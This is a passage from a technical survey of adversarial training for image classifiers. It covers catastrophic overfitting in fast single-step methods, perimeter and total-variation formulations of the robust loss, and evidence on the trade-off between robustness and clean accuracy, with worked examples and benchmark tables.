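Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retested both methods alongside about twenty others. On each dataset, they used the same architecture and schedule for every method and ran each three times at 8/255. They kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, so plain FGSM doesn't score zero. The accuracies below are under AutoAttack, with standard deviations.

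| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 16.6 ± 0.5% | 14.9 ± 3.8% | 33 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 25.4 ± 0.1% | 17.9 ± 0.2% | 94 min |
| ELLE | 32.5 ± 25.3% | 21.2 ± 2.4% | 18.8 ± 0.2% | 49 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 24.9 ± 0.5% | 18.8 ± 0.1% | 32 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 26.9 ± 0.2% | 19.8 ± 0.2% | 117 min |

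GradAlign gave consistent results but saved little time, and on Tiny-ImageNet it took about ten hours, compared with eight for PGD training. ELLE's spread on CIFAR-10 is consistent with one of its three runs failing almost completely. Its average accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack was still 47.2%, so that attack missed much of the weakness that AutoAttack found. N-FGSM, which has no linearity penalty and only adds stronger random noise before the single step, matched GradAlign in a third of the time.

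### Whether lost linearity is the cause

Since noise alone can succeed, an explicit linearity penalty may not be needed. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached the same conclusion by simplifying GradAlign. Aligning the logits instead of the gradients halved the training time and worked better, and they could then drop the alignment and keep only the noise on the images. Noise may still act by keeping the loss locally linear, so this result doesn't rule out the linearity explanation. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, offers more direct evidence against a strict version of that explanation. In experiments with a simple network, high local linearity appeared sufficient to prevent the collapse but not necessary.

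Other researchers look for the cause of the collapse in what the network learns from its training examples. Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, found that the network suddenly becomes very confident on certain training images as the collapse begins, and that removing those images from training mitigates the collapse. They saw similar jumps in confidence during robust overfitting and overfitting in ordinary training. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares FGSM perturbations to the triggers of a backdoor attack, which are patterns that a network learns to associate with a class. On this account, a single step offers too narrow a range of adversarial directions. Direct $\ell_2$ regularization did not prevent the collapse in those experiments.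 These accounts could be compatible with a loss of linearity, because a network that reacts to a specific perturbation pattern must change its output sharply within the budget.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of catastrophic overfitting, with checkpoints saved every few dozen batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and only then did robustness collapse, so the timing supports a link between the two. In a run with checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11% between two of them, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Robust accuracy measured with a weaker attack of three small steps rose to 86%.

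Pan also asked why training doesn't correct the error. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout the collapse, so he moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack along the way. On the paths after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its initial level, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its initial level. With so little change in the loss, gradient descent does almost nothing to move the weights back. The flatness may be somewhat overstated, because the training protocol used strong label smoothing, which replaces a label that is certain of one class with a mixture of classes. In its usual form, smoothing of 0.4 keeps the loss on ten classes above about 1.44, while uniform guessing gives 2.30, so a change of a few percent covers a fair part of the useful range.

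Training can also use the averaged weights without adding a penalty, by resetting the network to them whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than eight points. Pan applied this to a stronger single-step method that already penalized differences between clean and attacked logits. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did with them. Accuracy under AutoAttack with resets averaged 50.5%, level with multi-step training. Resets could not prevent plain FGSM training from collapsing, because its averaged weights eventually drifted out of the robust region too.

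## Penalties on the length of the decision boundary

Input-gradient and Jacobian penalties match adversarial training only when perturbations are small or the network is nearly linear. With two classes and a loss that counts errors instead of a smooth one, an exact match requires neither condition. The adversarial excess of any classifier is then exactly ε times a measure of the length of its decision boundary, weighted by the data near it.

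### An exact identity for error rates

*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2022) describes a two-class classifier by the set $A$ of inputs that it assigns to class 1. $A$ can be any measurable set, so the classifier doesn't have to come from a network. The paper uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the clean loss is the clean error rate.

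An attacker gains nothing from an input that the classifier already gets wrong. An input that it gets right becomes an error exactly when the region of the other class lies within ε. Therefore

$$\text{robust error}\;=\;\text{clean error}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)=\frac1\varepsilon\Big[P\big(y=1,\,x\in A,\,\mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\big)+P\big(y=0,\,x\in A^c,\,\mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\big)\Big].$$

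Here $A^c$ is the region that the classifier assigns to class 0, and the attacker's norm defines the distance. Bungert and colleagues call $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon$ a nonlocal perimeter. A strip of width ε along a curve has an area of about ε times the curve's length, so dividing the strip's probability by ε gives a length weighted by the density of the data. It is nonlocal because it depends on everything within ε of the boundary.

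On the scale of equivalences, this is equality of objectives. It holds at every budget and for every norm, on a whole data distribution or a finite training set. It also holds for a deep network, because the network's predictions define such a set $A$. The term $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$ is the boundary error from which Zhang and colleagues derived TRADES, so the algebra is not new. Bungert and colleagues add a proof that this term behaves like a perimeter, and use it to study the best robust classifiers.

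The penalty depends on the inputs and the labels. On a finite training set, it counts the correctly classified examples that an allowed perturbation can move across the boundary, so the boundary can be arbitrarily long and ragged where there are no examples nearby without adding to the penalty. A classifier that gets every input wrong has a penalty of zero, although its boundary is in the same place as the perfect classifier's.

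### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$, positive inputs belong to class 1, negative inputs belong to class 0, and ε = 0.1. The probability of an interval is half its length.

| Classifier | Clean error | Excess | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Threshold at 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| Threshold at 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
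| Threshold at 0, but wrong on [0.5, 0.7] | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Threshold at 0, but wrong at the single point 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The correct threshold has an excess of 0.1 because an attacker can push every input between −0.1 and 0.1 across it. Giving the wrong answer on the interval from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.1 of clean error and 0.1 of excess. The added excess comes only from the correctly classified inputs within 0.1 of either end, because the inputs inside the interval are already wrong.

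Shrinking the interval reduces the clean error but not the excess. Even a single wrong point adds 0.1 to the excess, since an attacker can move any input within reach onto it. Two wrong points at 0.6 and 0.65 together add only 0.125, because many of the same inputs can reach both. The penalty therefore discourages small islands of the wrong class, but it is only slightly larger for several islands packed closer together than ε than for one.

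Thresholds 0 and 0.05 have the same robust error in the table, because moving from 0 to 0.05 adds as much clean error as it removes from the excess. Every threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 has this robust error of 0.1, and no classifier can do better. An attacker can move a negative input and a positive input that are less than 0.2 apart to the same point, where the classifier must get at least one of them wrong. So even in this simple problem, adversarial training doesn't single out the threshold with no clean errors.

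Adding random noise instead of a chosen perturbation produces no such penalty, because noise can move a misclassified input to the correct side of the boundary and so make the error lower on noisy inputs than on clean ones. Bungert and colleagues show that training with noise of a fixed shape amounts to training on a blurred data distribution. A penalty reappears if the attacker can reject random perturbations that don't help the attack, and in special cases this penalty is a total variation already used to cluster data on graphs.

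### Soft classifiers and convexity

Bungert and colleagues extend the identity to soft classifiers $u(x)$ with values between 0 and 1. They use the ℓ1 loss $|u(x)-y|$. If the label is 0, the loss is $u(x)$ and the attacker looks for the highest value of $u$ within reach. If the label is 1, the loss is $1-u(x)$ and the attacker looks for the lowest. The excess is again exactly ε times a penalty, now a nonlocal total variation:

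$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\Big[\mathbf 1_{y=0}\Big(\sup_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}u(x+\delta)-u(x)\Big)+\mathbf 1_{y=1}\Big(u(x)-\inf_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}u(x+\delta)\Big)\Big].$$

Total variation measures how much a function rises and falls. It is related to the perimeter by slicing the soft classifier at every level $t$, which gives a hard classifier $\{u\ge t\}$ each time:

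$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\int_0^1 \mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(\{u\ge t\})\,dt .$$

The clean ℓ1 loss of a soft classifier is likewise the average of its slices' clean errors, so its robust loss is the average of their robust errors. In the one-dimensional example, let $u$ rise linearly from 0 at $x=-0.5$ to 1 at $x=0.5$. Its clean loss is 0.125 and its excess is 0.055, so its robust loss is 0.18. The slices are thresholds between −0.5 and 0.5, whose robust errors range from 0.1 to 0.3 and average 0.18. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, so no soft classifier does better than the best hard one, and slicing an optimal soft classifier gives an optimal hard one.

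The soft problem is easier because it is convex, meaning that the robust loss of a mixture of two soft classifiers is never higher than the same mixture of their losses. Bungert and colleagues use this to prove, under some technical conditions, that optimal robust classifiers exist and that the sets describing them include a smallest and a largest. In the example, these are given by the thresholds at 0.1 and −0.1. For ℓ2 attacks, at least one optimal robust classifier has a boundary without corners, even if all the classifiers with the lowest clean error have irregular boundaries. Other optimal robust classifiers can still be irregular.

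Convexity in $u$ doesn't make network training convex. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their outputs, and a network may be unable to represent the average of two functions that it can represent individually.

### Attacks as random walks

Convexity could still help with the inner maximum, which makes the objective non-differentiable. PGD training finds one strong attack and computes the gradient there. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the worst-case perturbation is unique, but *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* calls that assumption too strong for most practical cases.

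Suppose a training input has label 0 and the largest output within reach is 0.6, which the network gives at two different points. A gradient computed at one point can lower the output there while the other stays at 0.6, so the penalty doesn't change. The paper handles such ties by letting the attacker choose a probability distribution over moves of length at most ε instead of a single move. For each class, these distributions form a random walk, and for continuous $u$

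$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\max_{m^0,\,m^1}\;\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\Big[\mathbf 1_{y=0}\big(u(\tilde x)-u(x)\big)+\mathbf 1_{y=1}\big(u(x)-u(\tilde x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde x$ is the position after one step from $x$ of the walk for class $y$. Randomizing doesn't strengthen the attack, because the attacker can always put all the probability on a best move. But the expression inside the maximum is now linear in $u$.

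Where a convex function has a kink, subgradients take the place of the gradient. When the input space is compact, the walks that attain the maximum give all the subgradients of the penalty. In the example with two equally bad points, a subgradient can place all its weight on either point or split it between them in any proportion.

Image-processing researchers have long used formulas of this type to minimize the ordinary total variation with primal–dual algorithms, which alternate between updating the image and updating the variables inside the maximum. The paper leaves developing such an algorithm for adversarial training to future work. Finding the best walk still requires finding the worst perturbation of each input, so the formula doesn't remove the attacker's search.

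### Which classifier a small budget selects

As the budget shrinks, the nonlocal perimeter approaches an ordinary one. Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove this for ℓ2 attacks on a bounded region. Let $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ be the densities of the two classes, scaled so that together they integrate to 1. If both are continuous, the limit is

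$$\mathrm{Per}(A)=\int_{\partial A}\big(\rho_0+\rho_1\big)\,dS ,$$

the length of the boundary (or its area, in higher dimensions) weighted by the density of the data. Their proof establishes Gamma-convergence, a type of convergence suited to minimization problems: if minimizers of the approximating penalties converge, they converge to a minimizer of the limit.

In adversarial training, ε multiplies the perimeter, so for small ε the perimeter can only decide between classifiers whose clean error is equally low. Classifiers have the same clean error if their boundaries differ only where both classes are equally likely. Under an additional condition, Bungert and Stinson prove that as ε goes to zero, optimal robust classifiers approach, along a subsequence, a classifier with the shortest weighted boundary among those with the lowest clean error. The condition holds, for instance, if the densities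 are continuous and one of these shortest boundaries is smooth enough.

One of their examples shows why the condition matters. Inputs lie between −2 and 2. Class 0 has density 3/16 below −1 and 2/16 between −1 and 1. Class 1 has density 2/16 between −1 and 1 and 5/16 above 1. Every threshold from −1 to 1 has a clean error of 0.25. The limiting perimeter is 3/16 at −1 and 4/16 at the other thresholds, so −1 has the shortest boundary in this sense.

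But adversarial training does not favor the threshold at −1. At ε = 0.1, the robust error is 0.281 for a threshold at −1 and 0.275 for any threshold between −0.9 and 0.9, the lowest any classifier can reach. The perimeter gets close to 3/16 only if the threshold moves about ε to the left of −1, and the clean error this adds outweighs the reduction in perimeter. The condition rules out this case by requiring the shortest boundary to have approximations that differ from it by much less than ε.

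An experiment in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* shows the tie-breaking more directly. Inputs lie in a square, and inside a smaller central square each class is equally likely. Elsewhere one class has a probability of 90%. The best possible accuracy is 80%. Networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units were trained on 1,000 examples. Ordinary training fitted the random labels in the central square, and its boundary wound back and forth there. Adversarial training and a total-variation penalty both gave much shorter boundaries, with parts running parallel to the axes under ℓ∞ attacks and roughly diagonally under ℓ2 attacks.

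### A theorem for two-layer networks

The results so far allow any measurable classifier, and the small-budget limit also assumes that the data distribution is known exactly. The October 2026 paper on saliency maps moves to networks and finite samples. Its networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs, $f(x)=b_0+\sum_j a_j\max(w_j\cdot x+b_j,\,0)$, and the theorem concerns the objective

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\;+\;\varepsilon_n\,\mathrm{TV}_{\varepsilon_n}(f)\;+\;\frac{\lambda_n}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m_n}\big(a_j^2+\|w_j\|_2^2\big).$$

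Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $m_n$ is the number of hidden units, and the total variation is an average over the training set. The last term is weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing without limit. As $n$ grows, the budget must shrink to zero while

$$\frac{(\log n)^{3/2}}{\varepsilon_n\sqrt n}\to0,\qquad \frac{1}{\varepsilon_n\sqrt{m_n}}\to0,\qquad \frac{\lambda_n}{\varepsilon_n}\to\alpha,\quad 0<\alpha<\infty .$$

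The penalty contributes an amount of order $\varepsilon_n$, so errors from sampling the data and from using finitely many units have to shrink faster than $\varepsilon_n$, or they would hide the penalty's effect. Weight decay has to shrink at the same rate as the budget. One valid choice is $m_n=n$ and $\varepsilon_n=\lambda_n=n^{-1/3}$, which gives a budget of 0.046 for ten thousand examples and 0.01 for a million. Convergence may be slow, since the first of the three ratios falls only from 6.0 to 5.1 between these two sample sizes.

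Under these conditions, the networks that minimize the objective converge, along a subsequence, to a function with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such functions, the limit minimizes

$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,\big(\rho_0(x)+\rho_1(x)\big)\,dx\;+\;\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

The first term is the average dual norm of the output's gradient. The second, the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a two-layer network of unlimited width can represent $f$. For a linear function the sum is $\|w\|_*+\alpha\|w\|_2$, so adversarial regularization and weight decay are separate terms, and neither replaces the other.

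Under ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is ℓ1, which favours gradients with a few large components. According to the paper, this is why saliency maps, images that show which pixels most affect a network's answer, look sparse after adversarial training.

### Exact and loose equivalence

The paper calls its objective "loosely equivalent" to adversarial training with weight decay. It gives the ℓ1 loss and the 0-1 loss as cases where the equivalence is exact, and the slicing argument supports this for both losses when outputs are between 0 and 1. The theorem's networks can have outputs outside this range, where the equality can fail even for the ℓ1 loss. Suppose the label is 1, the output is 2, and an attacker can move the output anywhere from 1.8 to 3. The attack can raise the ℓ1 loss from 1 to 2, but the total-variation term adds only 0.2, the size of the possible drop in output.

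The theorem also assumes that some function with a finite Barron semi-norm attains the lowest expected loss. This is a strong assumption for the ℓ1 loss, under which the best output is 1 wherever class 1 is more likely and 0 wherever class 0 is. Functions with a finite semi-norm are continuous, so they can attain the minimum only if a band where the classes are equally likely separates the two regions. The assumption is more plausible for cross-entropy, since the best output varies smoothly with the odds if the classes overlap everywhere, but with cross-entropy the objective is only loosely equivalent to adversarial training.

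The experiments help close this gap because they use cross-entropy. In one, with a budget of 0.0587, the researchers trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units to tell frogs from ships in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured the sparsity of the input gradients on the Hoyer scale, which runs from 0 when all components have the same size to 1 when only one is nonzero.

| Training | Hoyer sparsity of input gradients |
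|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 0.12 |
| Ordinary with weight decay | about 0.12 |
| Total-variation penalty | 0.22 |
| Adversarial training | 0.20 |

The last two methods also gave similar robust accuracy, with a slight advantage for the total-variation penalty, and both were more robust than ordinary training. This is evidence that they produce similar trained networks, which is the weakest relation on the scale of equivalences. It is only a limited test of the theorem, because computing the total-variation penalty also requires an attack on every training image. Two methods that both train against worst-case changes in the output could behave alike even if the theorem didn't apply to them.

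Because of the dual norm, the theory predicts sparse gradients only for ℓ∞ attacks. Results on deeper networks fit this prediction, although the proof doesn't apply to such networks. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, larger ℓ∞ budgets in adversarial training made the gradients sparser, but training on ℓ2 attacks or using weight decay alone did not. The sparsity is only approximate, since in an adversarially trained ImageNet network most gradient components were very close to zero but few were exactly zero.

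### Cross-entropy, depth and fixed budgets

With cross-entropy, the penalty is roughly the total variation of the logarithm of the predicted probability. Since only the ratio of the probabilities matters, a drop from 0.9 to 0.3 for the correct class counts as much as a drop from 0.3 to 0.1. Under the ℓ1 loss, the excesses for these two drops are 0.6 and 0.2.

One can still slice this excess by level, but the slices no longer have equal weight. For inputs of class 1, the slice at level $t$ has weight $1/t$, which is 2 at the decision boundary $t=0.5$ and 100 at $t=0.01$. For class 0 the weight is $1/(1-t)$. Confident errors, far from the boundary at 0.5, can therefore drive much of cross-entropy training. Bungert and colleagues restricted their analysis to the ℓ1 loss mainly because the penalties for other losses are harder to interpret. They also note that the hard and soft problems may have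 different solutions under cross-entropy.

Depth is a separate obstacle. The theorem for two-layer networks relies on the Barron semi-norm to measure complexity and to guarantee that a sequence of trained networks has a limit. According to the saliency-map paper, ordinary deep networks have no comparable framework yet, but deep residual networks do, and the paper's results should extend to them. The theorem also describes networks that minimize the objective almost exactly, which gradient descent may not find.

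In practice, the budget also stays fixed while the amount of data grows. At a fixed budget, the perimeter does more than decide between equally accurate classifiers, and even with unlimited data the best robust classifier may differ from the most accurate one. The small-budget theorems don't cover this case. For standard adversarial training with other losses, the saliency-map paper predicts that the limiting penalty is the average dual norm of the loss's input gradient. If that is right, the limiting penalty for cross-entropy is the one given by the first-order expansion.

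## Whether adversarial training changes the goal of learning

Most regularizers make up for a shortage of data. Weight decay, for example, keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training sample, which would not be a problem with unlimited data. Adversarial training with a fixed perturbation budget may instead change the goal of learning, because the most robust classifier can differ from the most accurate one even with unlimited data.

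### Augmentation with examples that move

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples. When a trainer flips or rotates images at random, the copies come from a fixed distribution $Q$, and training minimizes the average loss over $Q$ from the first update to the last. Kukačka and colleagues call augmentation adaptive when an optimization procedure chooses the alteration, usually to maximize the network's error. Adversarial training is adaptive augmentation with a hard limit on the size of the change. Let $\mathcal U_\varepsilon$ be the set of all distributions that an attacker can produce by moving each example by at most $\varepsilon$. The objectives of fixed augmentation and adversarial training are then

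$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal U_\varepsilon}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big).$$

The worst $Q$ depends on the weights, so it moves as the network changes.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a popular view of adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation. Adversarial training perturbs each example to confuse the network as much as possible, and on this view the most confusing copy is also the most helpful one to train on. If that were right, adversarial training should improve accuracy on clean data.

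### The unlimited-data test

One way to tell whether a method only aids estimation or changes the objective is to check whether its effect vanishes with unlimited data. As the training set grows, the average training loss approaches the expected loss over the whole data distribution. A method that only aids estimation will then approach the classifier with the lowest expected clean loss, while a method that changes the objective will approach a different one.

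Fixed augmentation can fail this test too. Rotating handwritten digits by up to 180 degrees makes a 6 look like a 9, and no amount of data will resolve that ambiguity. So the test depends on how the alterations affect the learning problem, not on whether they change during training.

### A two-feature example

Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Feature 1 is also $\pm1$ and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Feature 2 is always $0.1y$. An attacker may change each feature by up to $\varepsilon=0.2$.

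| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of feature 2 | 100% | 0% |
| +1 if feature 1 is positive, otherwise the sign of feature 2 | 95% | 45% |
| Sign of feature 1 | 90% | 90% |

Feature 2 predicts the label perfectly, but the attacker can move it from 0.1 to −0.1 or back. Feature 1 is less reliable, but a change of 0.2 can't reverse its sign.

No classifier has a robust accuracy above 90%. Inputs with feature 1 equal to $+1$ and label $+1$ make up 45% of the data, and those with feature 1 equal to $+1$ and label $-1$ make up 5%. The attacker can set feature 2 to zero in both groups, which makes them identical, so the classifier must get at least one group wrong. The same holds when feature 1 is $-1$, so the classifier gets at least 10% of inputs wrong under attack. More data can't change this result because the argument already uses the exact distribution.

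The example also shows why the training examples have to change during training. Suppose a trainer attacks the feature-2 classifier once and trains a new classifier on the results. Feature 2 is now always $-0.1y$, so the new classifier can learn to reverse its sign, which gives 100% accuracy on the attacked set and 0% on clean inputs. Setting feature 2 to zero everywhere would give a better fixed dataset, because it leaves only feature 1 to learn from, and the best accuracy is then 90%. But the trainer would need to know the solution of the min-max problem to choose that dataset in advance.

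### Weight penalties that shrink and weight penalties that don't

A weight penalty can pass or fail the same test, depending on how its strength changes with the amount of data. Take ridge regression on the two features, which minimizes the expected value of $(y-w_1x_1-w_2x_2)^2$ plus $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. With unlimited data, the solution satisfies

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2}=\frac{0.8\,\lambda}{0.036+0.1\,\lambda}.$$

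The sign of the prediction follows feature 2 when $0.1w_2$ exceeds $w_1$, which happens for $\lambda$ below about 0.0046. Above that value, the prediction follows feature 1.

| λ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.17 | 7.83 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 2.68 | 90% | 90% |

A strong weight penalty favours feature 1 because it discourages a large weight on feature 2. If the trainer sets $\lambda=1/n$ for $n$ examples, the penalty falls below the threshold at around 220 examples, apart from sampling variation, and the classifier returns to 100% clean accuracy. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.01, the classifier never returns to 100%, however many examples it is trained on. A fixed weight penalty can therefore also change the goal of learning, and here it leads to the same predictions as adversarial training.

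Trainers usually tune $\lambda$ on held-out data, so it can shrink when less regularization is needed. They keep $\varepsilon$ fixed because it describes what an attacker can do, which doesn't change when they collect more examples.

### When the two goals agree

With a budget below 0.1, the attacker cannot reverse the sign of feature 2, so the feature-2 classifier scores 100% on both measures and the conflict disappears. Suggala and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their margin condition requires that at least one classifier with the lowest possible clean error keeps the same answer everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of each input, except for a set of inputs with probability zero. If this holds and the trainer can choose any classifier, every minimizer of the expected robust 0-1 loss also has the lowest possible clean error. The result extends to the logistic loss if the probability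 of each label stays at least a fixed distance from one half.

If no most-accurate classifier meets the condition, then with a large enough weight on the adversarial excess, the minimizer no longer has the lowest clean error. In the two-feature example at $\varepsilon=0.2$, the clean error plus a weight $a$ times the excess is $a$ for the feature-2 classifier and 0.1 for the feature-1 classifier, so the goal changes once $a$ exceeds 0.1. Both standard adversarial training ($a=1$) and training on an equal mix of clean and attacked examples ($a=0.5$) exceed this threshold.

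Adversarial training can also matter when clean and robust accuracy don't conflict. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the sign of $x_2+0.09x_1$ also has perfect clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is only 90%, because an attacker can flip its answer whenever feature 1 disagrees with the label. Clean accuracy can't distinguish this classifier from the sign of $x_2$, even with unlimited data, but adversarial training can.

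A robust loss that stays high with more data doesn't prove that the goal has changed. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* derives the best rate at which any method can reduce the worst-case error when predicting a continuous quantity. For functions of $d$ inputs with bounded slope, under absolute error, it is of order

$$r+n^{-1/(2+d)},$$

where $r$ is the size of the largest perturbation. Only the second term vanishes with more data. But the true function also has a worst-case error of at most order $r$, simply because its value changes when the input moves. The remaining error is a cost of being attacked, and a trainer who learned the true function would pay it too.

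### Clean accuracy as the training set grows

Tsipras and colleagues give both a theorem and an experiment. Their theorem concerns a distribution with one robust feature, which agrees with the label with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features, each equal to $\eta y$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average predicts the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the average of every weak feature. For any budget of at least $2\eta$, a classifier with clean error $\alpha$ has

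$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\alpha .$$

At $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. This bound holds even with unlimited data, as does the limit in the two-feature example.

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks against $\ell_2$ attacks on training sets of different sizes. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the training sets grew, the advantage shrank, and clean accuracy eventually fell below that of ordinary training. These results support the augmentation view for small datasets and contradict it for large ones, though the experiment doesn't show whether the drop in accuracy would persist with still more data.

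In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found that the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as they added labelled examples, which suggested to them that it could disappear with unlimited data. They argue that small image perturbations don't change what a person sees, so some classifier must be both accurate and robust. On this account, the gap comes from having too little data.

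Their explanation starts from the fact that even correctly labelled extra examples can increase error. Suppose the target is exactly $x_1$, so the true weights are $(1,0)$, and both features are zero in every training example. Regression that picks the smallest weights fitting the data gives $(0,0)$. Adding the correct example $x=(1,1)$ with target 1 changes the weights to $(0.5,0.5)$. If $x_1$ has variance 1 and $x_2$ has variance 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. One more example with a different ratio of $x_1$ to $x_2$ would determine both weights and remove the error.

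This led Raghunathan and colleagues to robust self-training, which other researchers had proposed to improve robustness. It involves training an ordinary network, using it to label extra images, and then training a robust network on both the original and the extra images. For noiseless linear regression, they prove that an idealized version of the method never has a higher clean error than the ordinary solution. They also tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and 500,000 unlabelled images.

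| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images reduced the drop in clean accuracy from PGD training from 7.9 points to 4.6. They did not improve the robustness of ordinarily trained networks, which stayed close to zero.

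Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, show that either trend can occur, depending on the budget $\varepsilon$. They study a linear classifier with loss $-y\,w\cdot x$ and a cap on the size of each weight. Suppose $x$ is one-dimensional and equals $y$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2, and the size of the weight is capped at 1. Adversarial training then sets the weight to 1 if the average of $yx$ over the training set is above $\varepsilon$, to −1 if it is below $-\varepsilon$, and to 0 otherwise.

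With unlimited data the average approaches 1, so if $\varepsilon=1.2$ the weight ends up at zero and the classifier learns nothing. With little data, noise often pushes the average past 1.2, which usually gives a useful weight by accident. The expected clean loss is −0.32 with one example, −0.38 with ten, −0.16 with a hundred and almost 0 with a thousand, while the best possible value is −1. More data eventually makes the clean loss worse here because the average becomes a more accurate estimate of a signal that the attacker can overwhelm.

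Min and colleagues prove that for small budgets, more data always lowers the clean loss. For budgets just below the strength of the signal, the loss falls, rises and then falls again as data is added, and the rising stage can be arbitrarily long. A gap that grows or shrinks over some range of dataset sizes may therefore not keep doing so with more data, so the growing gap in the experiment by Tsipras and colleagues doesn't prove that the goal has changed.

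### Larger datasets

Later work has trained on far more data, but some loss of clean accuracy remains. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network with TRADES on 500 million samples, mostly images from generative models. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is about two points higher than the most accurate robust network in the previous table, but still below the 95.2% that Raghunathan and colleagues got from ordinary training on the original dataset. Flaws in the synthetic images could explain part of the shortfall.

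Bartoldson and colleagues also checked whether the attacks changed what the images showed. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the network. They judged 727 of these, or about 7% of the test set, to be invalid because the original label no longer fitted. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network.

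This weakens the argument that small perturbations never change what a person sees, though the study was small. The margin condition could still hold, because it concerns only inputs that occur in the data, and a horse image perturbed to look like a deer may not resemble any real photograph. A classifier could label such an image a horse without losing any clean accuracy.

Bunzel (2026) measured the loss in clean accuracy across 186 published robust models in *VanillaBench*. The table covers the models for which he found the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture.

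| Benchmark | Models | Mean change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |

Including approximate architecture matches brings the total to 184 models, of which only two beat their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points. The comparison doesn't control for training data or methods, so it shows how large the gap usually is but not whether more data would remove it.

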